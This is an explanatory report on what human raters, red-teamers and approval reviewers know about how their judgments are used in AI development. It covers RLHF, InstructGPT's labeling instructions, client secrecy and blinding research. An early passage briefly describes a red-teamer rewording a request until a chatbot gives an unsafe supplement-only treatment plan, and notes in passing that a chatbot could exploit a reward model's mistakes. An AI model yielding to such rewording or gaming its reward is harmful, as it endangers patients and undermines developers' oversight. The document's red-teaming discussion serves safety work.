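# What human raters and reviewers need to know about downstream uses of their judgments

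## How human judgments are used in AI development, and what the judges are told

Companies that build AI systems depend on people's judgments at almost every stage. People label images and text, compare chatbot answers, attack systems to find faults, and approve releases. Most never find out what happened to a particular judgment, and some don't know what their work is for. Whether that ignorance does harm depends on which fact the person lacks and on the downstream use, meaning what someone later does with the judgment.

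A rater, also called an annotator or labeler, labels, scores or ranks items. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that the developer can find the fault. An approval reviewer is someone whose sign-off a company requires before it releases a system or lets the system take some action.

In 2025 a rater in Arkansas described a task in which a language model suggested ginkgo, a herbal supplement, for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs cause. The rater called the suggestion completely false, and worried that users would treat themselves and put off seeing a doctor. The account comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of data workers in the United States by the Alphabet Workers Union and an advocacy group. (The medicine is less settled than the rater thought: at least one randomized trial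 found that a ginkgo extract eased the symptoms. Whether a chatbot should recommend it to a stranger is another question.)

### One medical answer, three judgments

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to handle such questions better and shows a rater two answers to the same patient. Answer A recommends ginkgo and gives a dose. Answer B tells the patient to talk to the doctor who prescribed the drug. The rater picks B, and the developer stores the choice with many thousands of others.

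A red-teamer poses as a patient who has decided to stop taking an antipsychotic, and keeps rewording the request until the chatbot lays out a plan for managing the disorder with supplements alone. The developer receives the transcript, and its engineers can pair it with a better answer for training, keep it as a test for later versions, or count it in a failure rate. *Surge AI*, Contrary Research's profile of a large data-labeling company, describes a commercial version of this work, in which annotators try to break the safety and security rules of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and then advise on how to fix it.

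An approval reviewer usually sees the ginkgo answer only as part of a statistic, such as the share of medical answers that raters marked as harmful. The reviewer may also see a few of the worst transcripts before deciding whether to release the new version. Other approval reviewers decide on single actions. For example, when an assistant drafts an order to an online pharmacy, a person has to click to approve it before the order goes through. That click takes effect immediately, while a rater's choice takes effect less directly.

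### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers usually use human judgments to train AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built it with a team of about 40 contractors.

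The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The number means nothing by itself. What ties it to human judgments is an assumption about differences:

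$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%.

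Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, it minimizes the penalty −log σ(*r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser)). If the reward model scores the ginkgo answer two points higher and the rater picks the other one, the penalty is about 2.1. If the rater picks the ginkgo answer, the penalty is about 0.13. A choice that contradicts the reward model's scores therefore changes the model much more than one that matches them.

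In the last step, the chatbot answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the chatbot toward answers that scored well. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model limited how much the chatbot could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

So when a rater picks the cautious answer about tardive dyskinesia, the choice slightly changes a general measure of quality, which is then used to score answers about other drugs and illnesses that the rater will never see. The same formula also handles disagreement among raters. If 70% of them prefer the cautious answer, the best fit scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the other answer. The 30% who disagree narrow the gap, but the chatbot still learns to pursue the higher score. Such disagreement is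 common. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Some of the processing would be hard for raters to guess. The rating screen encouraged labelers to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, but OpenAI dropped the ties before training the reward model. A labeler who marked a tie because they were unsure about the pharmacology therefore contributed nothing to the reward model's training on that pair.

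OpenAI also used the labelers' judgments to evaluate the finished models. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. The paper reported this result as evidence that the method worked, and OpenAI did not use it for training. A rater comparing two answers about tardive dyskinesia could be helping to train a model or to evaluate one, and the screen might look much the same.

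### Five things a judge may or may not know

"Knowing what it's for" covers several different facts, and a person can have one of them without the others.

| What the person may know | In the ginkgo case |
|---|---|
| The exact question | Whether to pick the answer that is truer, safer, more useful or simply more pleasant to read |
| The purpose | Whether the choice will train a medical chatbot, test one, or teach a filter to recognize bad advice |
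| The stakes | Who will rely on answers like these, and what happens to them if an answer is wrong |
| The aggregation rule | How many other people judge the same pair, and whether their choices turn into a majority, an average or training data for a reward model |
| The client | Which company or government agency ordered the ratings |

The same output can be harmful in one use and helpful in another. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that toxic text is harmful when a chatbot produces it for a customer, but might help to train a more accurate toxicity detector. Early in the project, they asked labelers whether each output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs. They replaced it with narrower questions about whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, denigrated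 a protected class, contained sexual or violent content, or gave harmful advice.

The researchers could not have told labelers the eventual use because they did not know it either. The prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, not from finished products. The researchers therefore changed the question to one that labelers could answer without knowing the purpose or stakes. This change took little effort, but someone else must later decide what a count of "inappropriate for a customer assistant" implies for, say, a medical product.

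### What OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper includes an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations. The excerpt is old by present standards, but it is unusually complete and fairly informative about use. OpenAI told labelers that a user had submitted each task, that the outputs were meant to help that user, and that their job was to judge whether the outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A harmless output was one that did not cause physical, psychological or social harm, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Bad real-world advice counted against an output.

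For most tasks, OpenAI told labelers to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They could reverse that order only if the more helpful output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two outputs were about equally helpful but bad in different ways, labelers had to consider which was more likely to harm an end user, and mark a tie if the task did not make that clear. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked labelers to imagine needing help with the task themselves and to choose the answer they would want from a customer assistant.

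Labelers can infer something about the stakes from these rules, even though the rules name no product. A labeler judging the ginkgo answer knows that medical advice is in the high-stakes group, so the exception for helpfulness does not apply and the cautious answer should be preferred. The guiding question is less reliable here because it is about what the labeler would like to receive, and a labeler may not be much like a person with tardive dyskinesia who is tired of the side effects of medication.

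For the training data, OpenAI reversed these priorities and had labelers treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that order, the ginkgo answer has a better chance of being preferred because it at least gives the patient something to try. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting those first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much risk is acceptable varies by application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

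OpenAI therefore trained InstructGPT on one ranking of values and graded it on another. Labelers could know the exact question in each phase, but they could not tell from it whether their answers would be used to train the model or to evaluate it. That purpose determined whether a preference for the helpful answer would shape the model's behavior or count against it.

The InstructGPT labelers also went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, an advantage that seems to have become rare. In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, though the team had 40 labelers and those who responded were probably happier than those who didn't.

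### Guidelines since then, and the move to experts

Later guidelines have mostly reached the public through leaks. Surge AI, which hires contractors through a subsidiary to train models such as Anthropic's Claude, had safety guidelines for labelers that covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content. Futurism reported that *Inc.* magazine had found the document, last updated in July 2024. It included reasons for its rulings. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people, because the user might only want harmless humor. A labeler who has read this knows the exact question and some of the reasoning behind it, which helps with cases the guidelines did not foresee.

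Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, described instruction guides for the hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. One guide defined an excellent response as one that understands what the user wants and gives helpful, accurate assistance in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Sometimes the reviewer also sees a short summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT about, and occasionally where the user may live. Reviewers must escalate anything with possible safety concerns or personal information.

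The people working on this project know who the client is and what the work is generally for; the worker whom Cox interviewed spoke freely about ChatGPT's users. A summary of a user's past chats can even make the stakes clearer, since a question about ginkgo reads differently if the same person has asked about stopping an antipsychotic.

Developers also publish long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026, and Anthropic has the constitution for Claude that it published in January. It would be natural to give these to raters, but it is unclear how often anyone does. Raters may instead work from a document that the developer has never seen. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* described a spreadsheet of websites that Surge AI's workers could and could not draw on while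 making Claude more helpful, honest and harmless. The *New England Journal of Medicine* was permitted, while *The New York Times* and Reddit were forbidden. Anthropic said that Surge AI had drawn up the list without its involvement. A rater checking the claim about ginkgo would then be following a vendor's idea of good evidence, which may not match the developer's.

The work of human raters has changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese account of the trade from 凤凰网, reports that preference ratings from general workers produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work.

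Mercor, a company that recruits such professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. OpenAI's Project Stagecraft pays people from many occupations at least $50 an hour to produce material about their jobs, according to Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the recruits.

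Written criteria, or rubrics, let a single judgment affect many more answers. A neurologist might write the criterion "does not suggest a supplement in place of prescribed treatment", which a grader, often itself a language model, can then apply to any number of answers. The neurologist never sees those answers and cannot make exceptions for unusual ones. Developers also have models compare answers without a person reviewing each comparison. There seems to be no public figure for how much preference labeling has moved from people to models, or from general workers to experts. Mercor's figure of 30,000 is evidence that expert work is large in scale, but little evidence of what it has replaced.

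### Why clients keep the purpose and their names back

Raters with more expertise have not been told more about how their work is used. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist and marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Katya knew the task in detail, but nobody said whose AI it was or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". On the next project, Katya had to guess from the material, which looked like conversations with Malaysian and Vietnamese users practicing their English.

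Raters sometimes don't even know what the task is when they accept the job. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a *Guardian* investigation by Varsha Bansal, in which a technical writer from Texas accepted a job as a "writing analyst" and learned in the first days that it consisted of rating and moderating text from Google's AI.

Commercial secrecy explains part of this. A competitor who saw a large order for questions about movement disorders could infer where a developer's model is weak, and perhaps what the developer plans to sell. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), a study based on interviews with 25 Indian annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 engineers, lists non-disclosure agreements among the extra services that annotation firms provide, along with project management and quality control.

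Listings on the open platforms very commonly leave out the final client and identify projects only by a short description or a nickname, and workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*. In *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, Shikha Silliman Bhattacharjee of the labor-rights organization Equidem argues that technology companies use these agreements to silence data workers through fear and self-censorship. The agreements restrict what workers may say, not what clients tell them. But they compound the clients' secrecy, because workers who may not discuss a project will find it hard to pool their clues and work out what it is for.

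Long supply chains can also keep raters from learning how their judgments are used. AWU-CWA and TechEquity note that big technology companies pass data work down long chains of suppliers and online platforms. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) reports that the work of the thousands of people who label and clean the data stays largely invisible. The German development agency GIZ (2026) describes the chains across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa as fragmented and opaque, with many workers lacking written terms of employment. American chains can be just as long. Some of the people who rate answers for Google work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, and others work for one of at least seven staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic. Each company needs to know only enough to order work from the next, so a rater's supervisor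 may not know what the work is for, even if nobody decided to keep that from the rater.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for hiding the client than for hiding the purpose. A company could tell raters that their choices will train a consumer chatbot that answers medical questions, and still keep its name and plans secret. For some clients, though, the name is what a worker would most want to know. Tech Policy Press recounts how gig workers in Africa unknowingly helped the United States military after the data-work platform Appen became a supplier to a secret unit, Big Safari. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism uncovered the arrangement. Workers who knew the client might no longer agree to label aerial photographs, even if knowing made no difference to the accuracy of their labels.

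### What requesters and workers report

Researchers have studied the people who order data work, known on the platforms as requesters, less than the people who do it. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters in the United States between November 2022 and January 2023 for *The Problems with Proxies* (2024). Thirty-eight were running research tasks and 14 were running commercial ones. Forty-six had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

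Most requesters had only a vague picture of their workers. They spoke of "the general public", and one spoke of "strangers on the platform". Instead of getting to know workers, they relied on filters and checks. They required past approval rates of 95%, 98% or 99%, or a history of 50, 100 or 1,000 completed tasks. They also timed answers, logged keystrokes and planted trick questions. They blamed "bad actors" for data that looked bad, but did not wonder who had produced the data that looked good. Several academics resented workers who did the tasks for money, because they had expected a sincere interest in contributing to knowledge.

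One of these checks made pay depend on the aggregation rule, because some requesters treated the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it. Suppose five workers judge the ginkgo answer. Four find it plausible, but the fifth, who has nursed patients with the disorder, disagrees. Under that rule, the fifth worker loses the fee for the task and some of the approval rating that gives access to future work. Knowing the rule would give workers a reason to guess what the others will say, but those who didn't know it would be penalized without learning why.

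Rothschild and colleagues studied how requesters see and screen workers, so their interviews don't measure how often requesters disclose a purpose. The interviews do suggest that many requesters had never learned how to deal with workers. Seventeen had picked up the practice from colleagues, 15 from search engines, and only three had explicit help from the platform company. The sample came through students' and teachers' networks and predates most of the boom in chatbot training.

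AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with complaints, so the percentages are better read as evidence of common problems than as estimates for the industry. In the survey, 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, 15% called their training highly effective, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Slightly more than half (52%) thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 54% worried about surveillance. The survey gives no figure for how many workers do not know what their labels are for, but some said in interviews that they did not know, including one who had labeled satellite images and wondered about their use.

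The problems the survey documents best concern the exact question raters are asked, the most basic of the five facts. An AI fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that they accounted for 75% of all poor or unusable work. Google previously encouraged raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under the new policy, a rater without medical training who is asked "Is this treatment advice sound?" is in effect answering something closer to "Is this clearly written?", but the rating may still be used to develop a model that gives treatment advice.

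Time limits have a similar effect. Among the 69% of respondents whose jobs set average times for tasks, more than half said the limits were often too short for accurate work. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, recalled that managers told raters who did not know something to ask Gemini, Google's own model, and move on after five minutes instead of researching for an hour. A rater who followed that advice on the ginkgo answer would be passing one model's opinion to another as human feedback.

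## Four views on how much raters and reviewers should know

Medical researchers deliberately keep some facts from the people who score patients in clinical trials, and some researchers who study data workers doubt that information alone would help those workers much. So the obvious response to this secrecy, telling raters more, is disputed. Most of the disagreement is among four positions. Clients could tell raters what the work is for, hide anything that might sway a judgment, or explain the rule raters are applying but not the consequences of their judgments. They could also give raters some say over the rule, because people who can't question their instructions may gain little from understanding them.

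### Tell them what the work is for

People who favor disclosure expect it to make raters more careful. The annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed in India mostly labeled images for self-driving cars, and many were proud of their work. One said it had to be free of errors because wrong data would make the machine predict wrongly and leave the manufacturer with a defective car. More than half of the annotators were first drawn to the job by its connection to AI, but firms trained them on the labeling tools and barely mentioned AI. Of the 12 practitioners in the study who relied on such labels, only one worked at a company that told annotators how their work had improved the model. We can't tell from the interviews whether proud annotators made fewer mistakes, but telling annotators about results takes a client very little effort.

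Some people who order labels also want annotators to understand more. In *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 machine learning practitioners about how they build datasets, and concluded that annotators and the quality of their work affect data quality more than anything else. They recommended helping annotators understand their work, and constant, quick communication between annotators and project managers.

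Knowing the purpose should also help with cases the instructions did not foresee. One annotator in Wang and colleagues' study labeled grass along a roadside. The client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction that the guidelines never mentioned and that was sometimes hard to see. The annotator knew that a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimeters away from any object it detects. If a fence stood beside the road, the car would never get near the grass, so the distinction made no difference. The client may have had another use for the images, but then the annotator needed to know about it.

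The last argument for disclosure is that people can't refuse or object to a use they don't know about. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, describe a project at an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. A large e-commerce corporation wanted a system to detect forged identity documents. Workers had to photograph their own documents and their family members', then make altered versions with a different name, address or face. They all signed a consent form, but some were uneasy. A manager recalled having to persuade them that nobody would use the documents for a crime or anything else bad, without revealing too much of the client's idea, because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The project may have been harmless, but the workers had to take a manager's word for it, which is a poor basis for consent.

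### Hide what could sway them

People who favor blinding, which means deliberately withholding information from a judge to prevent bias, worry that even an honest judge who knows the consequences of an answer will skew it. Itiel Dror, who studies bias in forensic experts, argues that bias affects competent and dedicated people, and that experience can make it worse. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, also rejects the idea that people can overcome a bias by trying, and writes that the effort sometimes strengthens it. If that is right, asking raters to ignore what they know won't help much, and it would be better not to tell them in the first place.

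Medicine has the best numbers on this. In many clinical trials, the person who decides whether a wound has healed or a patient has improved is blinded, meaning they do not know who received the new treatment. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. For each trial they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds of failure without it, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

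For example, suppose blinded assessors count 50 unhealed wounds among 100 treated patients and 60 among 100 untreated patients. Unblinded assessors with the average bias who also counted 60 among the untreated patients would count only about 39 among the treated ones.

A few misjudgments were enough to produce this bias. In the trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their results. A client who checks labels only by measuring how often raters agree could easily miss a bias of that size. Unblinded assessors were also more lenient in general, reporting 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among untreated patients and 35% fewer among treated ones.

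Later work makes the effect look smaller and less general. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, and got a ratio of 0.86. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect (1.01) in studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as deaths. For side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no difference (1.00), even when the outcomes were subjective. The last two results come from comparing different trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding, so the comparisons within trials deserve more weight. Those comparisons support blinding for judgments that leave the assessor some discretion, as most ratings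 of chatbot answers do.

Forensic scientists have a version of blinding that controls when an examiner learns information about a case. Dror notes that over 40% of formal requests to fingerprint examiners include the suspect's criminal history, which has nothing to do with whether two prints match. Such facts can change what people see. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes looked more like the criminal, although the researchers had assigned the histories at random.

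Examiners can do without a suspect's criminal record, but they can't compare fingerprints without seeing the suspect's. For information that is relevant but biasing, Dror recommends linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner records the features of the crime scene print before seeing the suspect's. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a handwriting expert should likewise study the questioned document before looking at the suspect's writing. Dror applies the same reasoning to second opinions. In April 2024 an Oregon court refused to hear that a second firearms examiner had confirmed the first one's conclusion, because the second examiner already knew that conclusion.

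Staged disclosure could also work for raters. A rater could first record whether the chatbot's ginkgo answer tells a patient to replace a prescribed drug. The rater would then learn that the answer came from a product for patients and judge whether it was acceptable there. This would give the client judgments from before and after the rater knew about the use.

These practices mostly hide facts about the case, so they support hiding downstream uses less than they seem to. An outcome assessor doesn't know which treatment a patient received, but usually knows that the scores will help decide whether the treatment works. A fingerprint examiner knows that someone may go to prison as a result. The closest equivalent in AI development is to hide which model wrote which answer, and someone who wants raters to know the purpose can accept that.

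Two of Dror's other examples are closer to a rater's situation. Experts in court cases tend to favor the side that hired them, which suggests knowing the client can bias a judgment. Forensic pathologists may avoid calling a death in police custody a homicide, because ruling it "natural" or "undetermined" often spares everyone a full investigation. A rater who knows that a "harmful" label will delay a product launch is in a somewhat similar position, especially if the rater's employer wants to keep the developer as a client.

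### Give them the rule and leave out the stakes

One compromise is to tell raters exactly which question they are answering and leave the consequences to whoever uses the answer, much as many courts ask jurors to decide guilt without considering the sentence. Dror recommends a similar division of labor in criminal investigations, where people who aren't responsible for combining the lines of evidence "should only receive the information they need to do their work". To compare fingerprints, an examiner needs to know about the ridges, the surface and the technique used to lift the print, but not the detective's theory of the crime.

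There is a good argument for this from decision theory. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability *p* that the ginkgo answer breaks a rule against harmful medical advice. Missing a real violation has a cost *M*, and flagging a harmless answer has a cost *F*. Flagging is the better choice on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of a fault at which the rater should start reporting one. If a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed violation is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. So a rater who puts the probability at 30% should flag the answer in the second case but not in the first.

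If raters flag more readily because patients might be hurt, a developer who sees a flag can't tell whether the rater was fairly sure of a violation or just cautious. If the developer then adds its own safety margin for medical advice, it counts the same stakes twice. The same label may also go into several products where errors do different amounts of harm, and raters, who never meet the users, are not well placed to estimate that harm. OpenAI divided the work in a similar way when it stopped asking InstructGPT's labelers whether outputs were "potentially harmful."

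However, a rater who must answer yes or no has to use some threshold. If the client says nothing about the stakes, each rater will choose their own threshold, and the labels will vary for reasons that nobody can see. To prevent this without revealing the stakes, the client could set the threshold in the instructions ("flag anything that more likely than not breaks the rule") or ask raters for a probability and apply the threshold later. This position also requires that raters can understand the rules without knowing their purpose, and it is far from clear that they always can.

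### Give them a say

Miceli and Posada are more concerned with power. Between 2019 and 2021 they studied three labeling platforms in Venezuela and the company in Buenos Aires, analyzed 210 instruction documents, and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They argue that clients use instructions to impose their own way of interpreting the data, and that workers obey because they can't afford not to.

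Some of these workers knew what their labels were for. One Venezuelan platform put new workers through an unpaid week-long "boot camp", where, as a worker called Cecilia recalled, the trainers said that "you have to think like a machine and not like a human". They explained that if a worker labeled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might crash into a police car, and the worker would be at fault. Cecilia had heard the purpose and the stakes of her work but had no power to change the categories. Approval reviewers can be in much the same position.

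The instruction documents included threats, such as a warning that workers who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. The client decided what counted as low quality. An engineer at a German computer vision company said, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," and explained that the guidelines came from the client's business requirements. Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, said that a sentence like "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the client's criteria, but that a Latino would read it differently. A label that departed from those criteria would be marked wrong. In another task, workers sorted faces into racial groups that many of the Latin American workers thought made sense only in the United States. Most labeling software offered only a fixed menu, so workers couldn't add a category they thought was missing.

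Workers' objections rarely reached clients. Platform workers had no way to send them feedback, and managers at the company in Buenos Aires filtered workers' concerns first. Most workers also had a lot to lose by objecting. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average, when, by their account, the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One used these earnings to buy insulin.

The annotator who questioned the distinction between grass and gravel is perhaps the best example. This informed worker raised a sensible objection based on how the product would behave, just as supporters of disclosure hope workers will, but it was dismissed as laziness. Only one of the 25 annotators in that study described a client adopting a suggestion, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labeling tool.

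*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, offers more recent support for this position. Munir and colleagues argue that agreement among workers is often "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent". Requesters who pay only for the most common answer are literally refusing to pay for dissent. If the argument is right, explaining the purpose to workers may change what they think without changing what they submit.

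Supporters of disclosure can reasonably reply that clients get some of their authority from knowing more. When Miceli and Posada asked workers in Buenos Aires what they did if they were unsure about an instruction, most said they would defer to the client, who knew what the system was and how the company planned to sell it. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) similarly describes annotators who rarely questioned labels and assumed that clients knew best, because clients had the information about the product. Workers who had that information themselves would have one less reason to defer. Miceli and Posada count keeping workers uninformed among the things that alienate them from their work, but they also want better pay and less surveillance.

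All of this comes from interviews and documents, which are good evidence of how clients use their power but can't show how labels would change if workers had more of it. Most of the fieldwork also predates the boom in chatbot training. A neurologist paid to write grading criteria is probably freer to argue with clients than a Venezuelan platform worker was in 2021.

### What would count for each view

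The positions differ on five points, and evidence could help with all of them, though one is partly a moral question.

The simplest question is whether knowing the purpose makes people more careful. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of raters the same items, instructions and pay, and telling only one group what the labels are for. If the informed group made fewer mistakes, that would support disclosure. Enjoying the work more or labeling more items would not be enough. If both groups made as many mistakes, supporters of disclosure would lose one argument but could still say that workers have a right to refuse. If knowing the purpose helped only when raters could also ask questions, skip items or take more time, the people who put authority first would have a good case.

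Whether stakes distort judgment is harder to test, because a change in the labels isn't necessarily a distortion. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which members of those communities flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. They say that the students underestimated the aggression and that the community members were protecting their own communities. Someone who favors blinding could conclude from the same labels that the community members' stake biased them. To decide between these readings, researchers need items whose correct answers they know independently of the labels. If raters who hear about the stakes become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, that supports blinding; if they become better, that supports disclosure. If they can tell them apart equally well but flag more of everything,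 only their threshold has moved, and the client would do better to set the threshold itself.

A third dispute is whether a label can be valid if the rater doesn't know its use. The case for giving raters only the rule depends on their labels matching those of raters who know the use, and working equally well in different products. That case would be weaker if labels changed when raters learned they were deciding whether someone had broken a rule, and not just whether a feature was present. The racial categories in Miceli and Posada's study suggest another possible problem, that the client's menu of labels may contain no right answer. Telling raters more would not fix that, but letting them change the menu might.

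No experiment can settle whether ignorance excuses a person whose work does harm. If it does, a client who withholds the use also takes on the responsibility for it, which fits the view that consequences should be left to whoever makes the decision. But workers may care about what they contribute to even if nobody would blame them, and a survey could help show whether they would have turned down a job had they known the client or the purpose. If many said they would have, the client's silence took a real choice away from them, and the case for disclosure would be strong. If they would have wanted to refuse but couldn't afford to, telling them would mainly have made them feel guilty, and a way to say no without losing their income would be more urgent.

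The last point is whether people judge less responsibly when they are one of many. If raters become careless when they learn that four others will judge the same answer, a client has some reason to hide the aggregation rule. But if they are careless because they underestimate how much their own judgment counts, the client should tell them how much it counts. People who put authority first would expect raters to become less careless once any one of them can block an answer. If the number of other raters doesn't affect how careful anyone is, the client loses little by leaving the aggregation rule out of the instructions.

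## Does knowing the purpose make raters more careful?

People who hear that their work serves a good cause are often more willing to do it, and paid workers may also do more of it, but it is much less clear that they do it more accurately. Most experiments on this question vary what people are told about the purpose of their work, sometimes along with thanks or a hint of the stakes. The studies of radiologists discussed later concern only the stakes.

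### Tumor cells and "objects of interest"

The fullest test is more than ten years old. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to click on the center of every cell in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They all had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz before starting. The first image paid 10 cents, the second nine, and so on down to two cents, after which workers could continue at that rate for as long as they liked.

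The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups. They told the first group that they were helping researchers identify tumor cells, and thanked them for it. These workers heard words like "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before they labeled anything, and saw reminders in eight places on the screen. The second group got the same practical instructions but no reason for the work, and the video called the cells "objects of interest". The third group got the second group's instructions and a warning that nobody would keep their labels. After each image, they read that "NONE of your points will be saved because we are testing our system", but that they would still be paid.

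Chandler and Kapelner had built all the images from the same 90 cells, so they knew exactly where each center was. They measured coarse accuracy by counting the cells a worker clicked within five pixels of the center, and fine accuracy by counting those clicked within two pixels.

| | Told about cancer research | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
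| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Coarse accuracy, average worker | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Fine accuracy, average worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| How meaningful workers found the task (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

People clearly did more work when they knew its purpose. The share who labeled five or more images rose by 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a quarter. Because the pay fell with each image, workers who knew the purpose also earned slightly less per hour, averaging $1.34 against $1.41 for those told nothing, though that difference could easily be chance.

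The measured effect on accuracy depends on whether images or workers are weighted equally. In their main analysis, Chandler and Kapelner gave every labeled image equal weight and found that knowing the purpose raised fine accuracy by only 0.7 points, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 4. The averages in the table give every worker equal weight, which produces a gap of 2.5 points. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, that gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance would not often produce it. The two figures differ because workers who labeled many images count for more in the first one, and they were less careful. Images after a worker's tenth were labeled about 14 points less accurately.

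A client buying labels should care more about the first figure. But the second is at least as relevant to whether raters who know the purpose take more care, and it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

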